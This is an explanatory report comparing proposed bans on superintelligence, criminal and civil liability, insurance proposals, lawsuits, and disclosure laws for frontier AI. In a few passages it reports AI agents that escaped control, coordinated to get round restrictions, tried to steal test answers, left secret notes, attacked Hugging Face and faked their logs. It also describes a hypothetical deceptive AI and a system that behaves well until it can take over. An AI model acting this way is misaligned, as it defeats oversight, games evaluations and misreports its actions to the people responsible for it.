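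People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution, in which a company loses its charter and has to close. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, compares these penalties with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. It also presents the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises, such as those by Meta and OpenAI to halt development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely.

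### How the bills would treat the same company

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of £20 billion trains a group of AI agents to do AI research. The agents choose the experiments, design new models and train them, and no employee approves their plans between stages.

Under the UK draft, the company would be guilty of automating AI research as soon as it intentionally began this work, however well or badly the agents performed. The maximum fine would be 10% of its £20 billion annual turnover, or £2 billion, which is far more than the £18 million alternative. If the work continued, the court could add up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover of about £55 million for each further day. This daily fine could reach about £2.7 million, or £1 billion over a year.

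The chief executive who approved the project could go to prison for life, and the engineers who ran it could too, in principle. It is less clear whether the court could destroy the agents, because the destruction clause applies to items used in or produced by the development of superintelligence, and the company could argue that its agents were far below that level. The law would not apply if all the work took place abroad, but using foreign data centres would not exempt the company if its British staff carried out a substantial part of the project.

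Under the US bill, the company would have to stop during the pause if it used at least 10²⁵ operations to train the agents. Afterwards it could apply for a charter, and the department might allow the project with conditions. If the agents outperformed people in most domains, the project would be permanently banned, even with a charter. The main penalty would be dissolution of the company, regardless of its turnover.

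The UK draft would therefore prohibit this project earlier than the US bill would and expose its managers to longer prison sentences. The US bill might eventually permit the project, but a company that broke its rules could cease to exist.

### Why campaigners want criminal penalties

A £2 billion fine might not deter a company that expected automated research to earn it much more. The lawyer Katalina Hernández makes this argument about fines in general in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025), where she compares a ban backed by fines with corporate tax law. Multinationals pay lawyers to help them get as close as possible to tax evasion, and by her rough estimate they get away with about 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. She thinks an "80% avoided" ban on artificial general intelligence would be useless. Prison terms give people a stronger reason than fines to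 stay well within the law.

A prison term also punishes the executive who made the decision, and they cannot pass it on to anyone else. When a company is fined, its shareholders ultimately pay, and the executive may keep their job and their fortune. This difference matters most for executives who sincerely believe their systems are safe. A warning about extinction will not deter them because they do not expect it to happen, but they may still expect a prosecutor to enforce the law.

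Campaigners also argue that civil liability would fail in the worst cases because nobody might be left alive to bring a lawsuit. Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* is a recording and transcript of a debate between Tegmark and Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who opposes a ban. When Ball said that developers who recklessly release dangerous systems are already liable for the harm, Tegmark answered, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?" Ball conceded the point and added that even a survivable disaster could exceed any company's ability to pay. He said a pandemic that caused $100 trillion of damage would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most victims uncompensated.

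This argument supports acting before the harm occurs, but it does not by itself support prison terms. Harm that left nobody to sue would also leave nobody to prosecute. A regulator could also prevent the harm by refusing permission to train a dangerous model, without jailing anyone. Criminal penalties become useful when a company might ignore the regulator, and the US bill would use them for that purpose.

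Severe penalties could also make safety worse by discouraging people from reporting accidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders describes an incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. An employee who discovered something similar might hesitate to report it if they or their colleagues could go to prison. To address this, ControlAI's draft would require ministers to create a scheme that protects people who report accidents after taking proper precautions, and to grant immunity to whistleblowers who acted in good faith and took reasonable steps to prevent breaches. The sponsors' summary of the US bill mentions no such protection.

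Fortune reported that some people who could face prosecution under the US bill support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors for taking the danger seriously but did not endorse the ban, and called for "a more measured approach".

### What existing criminal law reaches

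Prosecutors can already charge AI developers with crimes, but for most ordinary US offences they would have to prove both a harmful act and that the accused knew the facts that made it criminal. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for lawyers, explains that this is difficult with generative AI because developers often cannot predict what their models will do, so they can plausibly say that they did not knowingly cause the harm. A company could therefore be safer from prosecution if it understood its model less well, unless it had deliberately avoided finding out.

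Recklessness is easier to prove than knowledge, but prosecutors have struggled to prove it too. Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. Prosecutors argued that executives had known about the defect and ignored it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company or its engineers and instead charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

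The case that most favours a prosecutor is that of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large dogs that killed a neighbour in the hallway of her apartment building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, people had repeatedly warned her, and she admitted she was not strong enough to control the dogs. California's Supreme Court held that her awareness that she was endangering someone's life could establish the malice needed for murder. A developer that kept running a system after repeated escapes might be in a similar position. Prosecutors could then use the incidents that Sanders and Casar list as evidence that the company knew of the danger.

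Existing law is weaker still when someone else misuses a model. To convict a developer of helping with the user's crime, prosecutors must generally prove that the developer intended the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts two cases. Managers of the website Backpage were convicted after staff edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on how to avoid detection. FedEx delivered drugs for illegal online pharmacies like any other parcel, even after government warnings, and prosecutors dropped their case against it four days into the trial. Most AI developers look more like FedEx, because they sell the same service to everyone.

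Homicide law also applies only after someone has died. Both ban bills would remove that limit by making development itself a crime. The UK draft would also make the guilty mind easier to prove, by presuming risk and requiring individuals to show their innocence. The US bill might be harder to enforce than it looks. If courts applied the usual requirement of knowledge, prosecutors would have to prove that the accused knew the facts that made the system superintelligent, and a model may gain abilities its developers did not expect. The pause would be easier to enforce, since a company knows how many operations it has used.

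### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Ball's main objection to a ban is that any legal definition would also cover systems people want. In his debate with Tegmark, he imagined an AI that had solved the open problems in mathematics, greatly accelerated science and become a better lawyer and programmer than any human. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without endangering humanity. A law that defined superintelligence by comparison with people would probably ban that system.

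The US bill's first definition is open to this objection even in its narrower form. A system that beats people in most domains could be dangerous or well controlled, and the permanent ban would cover both. The UK draft's main definition handles Ball's example better, because his system would be legal unless it could defeat the state. But he also imagined it speeding up AI research, and the rule on accelerants would still apply if it did so without human approval at each stage.

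A stronger objection is that the US bill may cover AI that people already use. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, existing systems have the traits the bill would ban. The bill calls these traits "superintelligence precursor characteristics", and they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reported that Casar had highlighted a ban on systems with these characteristics. When he and Sanders announced the bill, they said that AI had already helped create new viruses and that agents had escaped their developers' control. If a single precursor is enough for a ban, some current models would probably be illegal.

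The bill may be less drastic than that. Stan reports that the sponsors' detailed summary lists self-modification among the signs of danger to be monitored. If the department only had to investigate such systems and make developers remove the dangerous abilities, existing models could stay in use while it did so. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI. But a criminal law should not leave this to interpretation, because developers need to know whether they risk a warning or 20 years in prison.

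The two bills partly support Tegmark's earlier reply to such complaints, that political will comes first and definitions follow. Drafters produced definitions once legislators were willing to propose a ban, and the US sponsors appear to have tightened theirs within three weeks. But no legislature has yet had to agree on a definition, and even Sobel has used two. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes another of his proposals, which defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upset international stability. This definition is narrower in some respects than the one in his bill because a system would have to meet all three conditions.

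In the debate with Ball, Tegmark argued instead that the law does not need to define superintelligence. A regulator could require developers to show that a powerful system would stay under control, just as drug companies must show that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms. Ball replied that this was a licensing system, not a ban, and Tegmark did not dispute this. Ball also doubted that anyone could prove the safety of a system with so many uses, and feared that threatened industries would use the regulator to block useful technology.

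Licensing makes the crime much easier to define. Under the US bill's charter system, prosecutors would need to show that a company had trained a system above the threshold without a charter, not that the system was superintelligent. The most enforceable part of the bill may therefore be its licensing rules, which many incremental reformers could accept, rather than the permanent ban it is named for.

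Hernández thinks a ban can work if it prohibits specific precursors. She rejects definitions based on the final outcome, such as "AI that could cause human extinction", because a court could confirm that a system met the definition only after the disaster. In *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, TsviBT (2024) had asked whether vague definitions were really a problem, since the law routinely uses them. Hernández answers that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a similar mistake about AI.

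Her model is nuclear arms control, which relies on measurable limits. Inspectors look for 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, for example, and do not have to decide whether a weapon could end humanity. She suggests similar limits for AI abilities such as self-replication and systematic deception. The US pause instead sets its limit by computing power. She warns that legislators left to themselves will choose that metric because it is easy to measure, and that companies will then find ways around the limit.

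The UK draft follows her approach in part. It names the dangerous skills and would let prosecutors act long before anyone had built a superintelligence. But it has no equivalent of the 8 kilograms of plutonium. The Home Secretary could set thresholds for a material improvement but would not have to, and a result above or below a threshold would not settle whether an improvement was material. Developers, who could face life imprisonment, would therefore have to guess which improvements an expert would later consider meaningful.

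## Civil liability and lawsuits against developers

Civil liability makes a developer pay for harm without sending anyone to prison. Victims bring the case themselves and usually have to show only that their claim is more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than a prosecutor must meet. Advocates disagree about how much victims should have to prove and whether the prospect of paying damages would prevent a catastrophe.

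### What victims must prove

Suppose attackers get past a chatbot's safeguards and use its advice to make a nerve agent that kills 150 people at a railway station. Before releasing the model, the developer ran the same safety tests as its rivals, though its engineers suspected that determined users could still defeat the safeguards. The attackers have no money, so the victims' families sue the developer.

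| Basis of the claim | What the families must prove | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer failed to take reasonable care, and proper care would have prevented the attack | The families, if the developer followed normal practice |
| Product defect | A reasonable alternative design would have prevented the attack | The families, unless they can show that a safer design was available |
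| Strict liability | The model caused the deaths, and the law treats building it as abnormally dangerous | The developer |

An article in Lawfare explains that developers already owe a duty of care to everyone whom their work foreseeably puts at risk. But in *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil writes that courts interpret this duty narrowly. After a car accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether the developer had run the usual tests, not whether it should have built such a powerful model at all. Weil thinks a developer that took the standard precautions would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were weak.

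Product liability was meant to spare victims from having to prove carelessness. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that in cases about a product's design, however, it has moved back towards negligence. If nobody knows how to build a chatbot that resists every attempt to misuse it, victims' families may be unable to point to a safer design. Claiming that the developer should have given a better warning would not help them either, because the attackers wanted to cause harm.

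People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers are already strictly liable for the injuries that result. They must pay however careful they were, because these activities are uncommon and endanger others even when done with care. Weil thinks courts should treat frontier AI the same way. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, prefers to improve negligence law. He would add a "malfunction doctrine" like the one in product liability, which lets a court infer a fault from the way a product failed. This would help most when a model did something plainly wrong and the victims could not find out why.

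### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill that any US state could adopt. It would declare the development, training and release of frontier models an abnormally dangerous, or "ultra-hazardous", activity, so victims would not have to persuade a judge to put AI in the same legal category as dynamite.

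The bill would cover companies that have used more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run and that control a general-purpose model capable of causing catastrophic harm. It defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion of property damage. Deaths and injuries could come from a single event or add up over 12 months across all of a developer's models. A company could therefore be liable if its chatbots caused 100 separate suicides in a year. But if an attack killed 60 people and injured 200, the victims would probably have to rely on existing law.

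A developer could not defend itself by showing that it had been careful, or that the model had acted on its own or contrary to its design. If one company trained a model and another frontier developer modified it, victims could recover full damages from either, and the companies would then divide the cost. Developers that publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

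The developer's one remaining argument in the railway station case would be that the attackers caused the deaths, since the bill covers harm "caused by" a model. FLI clearly means to cover such cases, because its *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) uses help with a bioweapon as an example. Wording such as "caused or materially enabled" would make that intent clearer.

The bill sets no formula or cap for damages, so courts would apply their usual rules. If a court awarded $10 million for each death at the station, the developer would owe $1.5 billion. The state's attorney general could also seek penalties of up to $5 million per violation. That limit would not apply if the model had disrupted critical infrastructure, but it would apply if the model had killed people without doing so, a distinction that is hard to justify.

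FLI's first argument for the bill is that reasonable care is not enough, because frontier AI remains dangerous even with safeguards. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) gives this some support, noting that people can still get around AI safeguards after more than twenty years of research on such attacks. Under a negligence rule, companies only have to match the best existing precautions, so they have little reason to invent better ones. Strict liability gives them a reason, because they save money whenever they prevent harm. Weil reports that Ramakrishnan and two co-authors worry that strict liability might hinder innovation. He replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that it would discourage a release only when the risks exceeded the expected benefits, and that governments can subsidise useful AI directly.

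The second argument is that victims cannot find out what happens inside the companies. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) similarly finds that many laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to establish who is liable. Under FLI's bill, the families would not need to know how the developer had tested its model. They would still have to show that the attackers had used the model and that its advice had made a difference, and the best evidence might be in the developer's records.

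FLI's third argument is that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that build products with their models and have little ability to test or fix them. The bill would make such clauses unenforceable and exempt the smaller companies from its strict rule. Those companies could still be liable under other laws for their own carelessness, as a hospital could be if it ignored warnings about a model.

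### The Illinois bill to shield developers

Five months earlier, an Illinois state senator had introduced a bill with nearly the opposite effect. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. It covered harms that a model caused or materially enabled, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or through conduct that had no meaningful human involvement and would be a crime if a person did it.

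To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model and publish a report on its tests. It would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, so the families of the people killed at the station would have had to prove at least recklessness. The engineers' doubts about the safeguards might have helped the families. But Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. She also said that the law does not usually consider a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous.

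The bill would have protected developers from liability only for very large harms. Perversely, a merely careless developer could have owed damages if its model helped kill 50 people, but not if it helped kill 150.

OpenAI supported SB 3444, saying its approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The company also warned against inconsistent state rules and called for a national framework. The bill would have lapsed if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

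Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", but this did not mean that it wanted strict liability. According to Weil, Anthropic had told California legislators in 2024 that a developer should share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practice and the shortfall contributed to the harm. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough when nobody yet knows how to make these systems safe.

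SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Senate extended its deadline three times, then sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker instead signed SB 315, the disclosure and audit law, in July, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that only the state can enforce that law, which gives victims no right to sue. Illinois therefore did not shield developers from liability or make it easier for victims to win damages.

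### The lawsuit to stop frontier development

Some advocates have asked courts to stop AI development before a catastrophe happens. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want an order barring the companies from further developing their most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). One of the plaintiffs is the Alliance for Secure AI, which two months earlier had called for something more measured than the Sanders–Casar ban.

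The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts stop unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
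- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

Hacking is already illegal, but California has no law against developing superintelligence. Much of the case may therefore depend on the plaintiffs' claim that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that harms public health or people's enjoyment of their surroundings. The plaintiffs also say they were harmed themselves, because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

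Much of the evidence in these lawsuits comes from the companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July and hacked another company's platform. It also quotes Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". Quoting executives is effective in a complaint, but it could make them less candid about the risks.

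By 13 November no court had ruled on the case and none of the companies had filed a response. Even if the plaintiffs won, the order would bind only the companies they sued, so developers elsewhere could continue.

State governments have made narrower demands. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. In October, eight states asked courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it could ensure that the models were aligned with human values. Both demands are closer to a conditional pause than a permanent ban.

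Another lawsuit could make a voluntary slowdown harder. It accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of breaking competition law by agreeing to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Companies that want to slow down together might therefore need legal protection.

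### Whether damages can deter a catastrophe

Damages deter a company only up to the amount it can lose. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most 1% of its $50 billion, or $500 million. A safety measure that cost $1 billion and removed the danger would be well worth it for society, but not for the company. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be left to sue, as Tegmark pointed out in his debate with Ball.

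Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft could easily pay that much themselves. He thought most AI start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might manage only by raising more money from investors. Both have grown since, but a trillion-dollar catastrophe would use up nearly all the spare capital of US property and casualty insurers, which Trout puts at about $1.1 trillion. According to the complaint in the San Francisco case, Anthropic has told investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

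One reply is compulsory insurance, with Weil proposing that developers carry more coverage as their models become more dangerous. A developer that could neither get insurance nor raise enough money to cover itself could not deploy the model. It would have to pay for the risk in advance, and an insurer with its own money at stake would examine the model first. This matters because, as Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the dangers.

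Trout models his proposal on nuclear power, where US operators must carry insurance and their insurers employ engineers to inspect the plants. He would make AI developers strictly liable but cap the amount they owe, since unlimited liability would make insurance unaffordable. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make companies more careful. Weil opposes a cap because the public would then bear the worst losses. Trout replies that bankruptcy already limits what companies pay. Weil also argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to do this for AI of any level of ability. Trout now works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in compulsory insurance, but by his own figures ordinary insurance could pay only a small part of a trillion-dollar loss.

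**Punitive damages for near misses** are meant to make a company pay for the risk of a catastrophe while it can still afford to. Weil imagines an AI system that deceives people into joining a dangerous drug trial and hides this from its supervisors. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, for a total of $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

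The law would have to change a good deal for this to work. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award many times the actual harm, but in Weil's example the punitive damages are 200 times the harm. A jury would also have to estimate the chance of something that had never happened. Weil answers that regulators must make similar guesses, and would have to make them before a failure had revealed something about the system's dangers.

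The method also depends on how many warning shots occur for each catastrophe. Warning shots are accidents serious enough to alarm people but small enough to recover from. Weil reckons that if there were 1,000 for every catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If that loss is $20 billion, Trout's figure, the limit would be $20 trillion. With only ten warning shots per catastrophe, it would be $200 billion.

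A company could also learn to prevent small accidents without making a large one less likely. In the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil acknowledged this problem and proposed basing damages on how closely the risk of small accidents was linked to the risk of a large one. That may not help in the scenario MIRI fears most, in which a system behaves well until it can take over, because there would be no near misses for a court to punish.

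Trout suggests in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the government could act as the insurer of last resort and spend the fees on safety research, though he accepts that governments could not pay for extinction either. Chen et al. also favour combining liability with regulation, based on a mathematical model. In their model, liability can make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, but regulation can do better at limiting extreme risks. Liability has practical limits too, which Weil describes in *The limits of liability* (2024). Developers might move to countries with weaker rules, and governments that build AI themselves often cannot be sued.

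### Why both camps support liability

People who want to stop superintelligence often support strict liability because legislators could adopt it quickly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which calls for preventing the development of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, argues that lawmakers could clarify liability at once and develop detailed safety standards later. It would treat a powerful model as abnormally dangerous unless its developer showed that it was safe enough. It would also make executives personally liable, because fines may have little effect on such rich companies. Regulation would address harms that liability could not deter.

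Reformers who do not want a ban can support the same rule because it forbids nothing and requires no new agency. Weil presents it as a middle course between severe restrictions on research and leaving companies alone. He expects developers to judge precautions better than regulators could if they have to pay for their mistakes.

Compulsory insurance would let the two camps support one law while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. People who think superintelligence would probably kill everyone would expect every insurer to refuse to cover it, which would make the requirement work much like a ban. People who are less worried would expect insurers to cover most models at a price developers could afford. But FLI's bill does not require insurance, so a company could still release a model that every insurer had refused to cover.

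## The case for passing achievable laws first

Incremental reformers would rather win a modest law this year than campaign for a ban or a liability rule that may never pass and would protect nobody until it did. They think a modest law reduces some of the danger at once. They also expect it to make the next law easier to win, because it gives officials staff, legal powers and information that later governments are unlikely to give up.

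The immediate benefit is that companies' promises become enforceable. Suppose a company has promised to test every new model for its ability to help build biological weapons, but skips a test because a rival is about to release a competing product. The company risks only its reputation if the promise was voluntary, but the state can fine it if the promise appears in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires. A California Senate press release gave this as a reason for the bill, saying that the leading developers had already made voluntary commitments and that turning these into law would create "a level playing field".

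### Levin's ratchet argument

Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, argued in 2024 that AI safety advocates paid too much attention to the Overton window and too little to the ratchet effect, in which a small reform tends to be hard to reverse and to make the next one easier. He thought the more effective groups in Washington looked for small wins that were useful in themselves and reduced how much they would have to ask for next time.

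One of Levin's examples was the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in October 2023. It required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order did not stop anyone from training a model, but Levin valued it because it gave an office the job of collecting information about frontier models and the legal authority to demand it. Officials would gain experience interpreting the reports, and people would come to think it natural for the government to have them.

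If Congress later wanted to license the training of large models, it could extend that office's powers. Without the office, campaigners would have to persuade Congress to set up a new agency with powers over a subject few officials understood. Levin also pointed to the US farm lobby, which wins tens of billions of dollars in subsidies every year. He thought it had done this by staying on good terms with everyone and seeking small gains instead of making one huge demand.

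Levin admitted that he knew of little systematic evidence for either strategy. Someone with long experience in Washington disagreed with him, arguing that Congress now passes so few laws that those it does pass tend to be very large. Some are sweeping reforms, such as Obamacare, and others are must-pass bills to which members attach many small proposals. Sweeping reforms favour ambitious demands, but must-pass bills are a good opportunity for small ones, so the objection only partly undermines Levin's case.

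He made an exception for very short timelines, meaning estimates that AI will reach a given level of ability in about three years. If there were no time to build on small wins, he would rather take a 2% chance of passing a law that would solve the problem. With five years, he thought, advocates who won something in 2024 and more in 2026 would be better placed to get what they wanted by 2029.

### What happened to the 2023 order

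President Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it, and companies no longer had to report under it. Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which, according to the law firm Alston & Bird, told federal agencies to remove regulatory barriers to AI.

Levin had expected later governments to expand the reporting system, but the next president abolished its legal basis with a signature, which seriously weakens his example.

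Reformers can answer that executive orders are unusually easy to reverse. A president acting alone can cancel a predecessor's order, but needs a majority in Congress to repeal a law. That is a good reason to prefer laws to orders, but it also means the claim that small gains last applies mainly to laws, which are harder to win. Congress can also preempt state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft bill that would, for three years, override state laws on developing AI models.

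The revoked order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations survived in state law. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) points out that California's law uses it, and New York later adopted it too. A revoked policy can therefore still serve as a model for legislators elsewhere. But Levin's argument was mainly about offices and legal powers, and the states had to create their own.

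### How the main laws work

California, New York and the European Union require frontier developers to explain how they manage the most serious risks. The EU's rules cover more models and carry much larger fines.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations |
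| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets deadlines in days |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office | European Commission |

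Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* on 29 September 2025. Any developer with a model above the threshold must publish a transparency report when it releases a new one, and must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, decide when a risk is too high, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

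Large developers must review their frameworks every year. Every three months, they must also send the emergency office a summary of the risks from models they use internally, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that companies may not retaliate against employees who report catastrophic risks, and must give them a way to report anonymously.

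Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. A California Legislature analysis lists late changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and kept the assessments of internal models confidential. Companies often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, so this confidentiality may mean the public learns least about the most dangerous systems.

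The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the final version, signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in March 2026, copies much of the text of California's law. Its main addition is an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write regulations, including ones that add reporting duties. Large developers must file a statement with the office every two years, and privately held ones must name everyone who owns 5% or more of the company. Starting in January 2028, the office must also report to the governor and legislature, with any recommendations for changing the law.

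This is close to what Levin had in mind, since the office can add some duties without another law. But it cannot refuse to let a company train or release a model, and victims cannot sue under the law, which does not take effect until January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build products with the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

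In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that sets out how to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a straightforward way to show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Meta refused. Signatories write a safety framework and give the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death.

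The duty to reduce risks makes the EU's rules stronger than a pure disclosure law. A company that follows a poor framework complies with SB 53, but the Commission could still find its precautions inadequate and restrict the model's sale in the EU. The EU's fines can also be much larger. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine for a first violation would be $1 million in California or New York and $600 million in the EU.

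### Information for later laws

Reformers also value disclosure because nobody yet knows which precautions work best. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 report for the Carnegie Endowment by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, argues that legislators may write ineffective rules into law if they act too early, but that waiting leaves the public exposed to serious risks.

The Carnegie report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma. Companies have much of the technical expertise, so they design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while officials check their claims. Legislators can then base the next law on what companies tried and what went wrong. Singer and his co-authors think more legislation should follow SB 53, and they expect California to need fuller incident reports, better testing and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

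California has to compete for this expertise with the companies it oversees. Michael Chen, who helped write the report, already works at the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, another of the report's writers, has joined Anthropic.

Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries could also become a formality, since companies must file them even when nothing has changed. They will help only if the emergency office analyses them and shares what it learns. The think tank also expects the computing threshold to miss new models that are just as powerful but need less computation to train. The law provides for this by having a state department recommend updates to its definitions every year, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

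The public will soon be able to judge some of the results. From January 2027, according to the law firm ZwillGen, the emergency office must produce a yearly report with anonymised information about critical safety incidents. The report may contain very little, because the most serious known incident of 2026 fell outside the law.

### Rules that describe precautions but forbid little

Supporters of a ban object that these laws make developers describe their precautions but rarely forbid anything. The hack by OpenAI's escaped agents in the summer of 2026, which the San Francisco lawsuit cites, showed that even the duty to report can fail.

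According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had set them. About 1,200 found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

Jonathan Snow, an official at the emergency office, told a state hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. SB 53 covers a short list of incidents, such as those that cause injury or death, and counts dangerous deception only if it happens outside an evaluation. Nobody was physically hurt, and the agents carried out the hack during an evaluation. New York's list also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so its 72-hour reporting deadline might not have helped.

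There is little sign that California has enforced SB 53 in other ways. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying. Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs".

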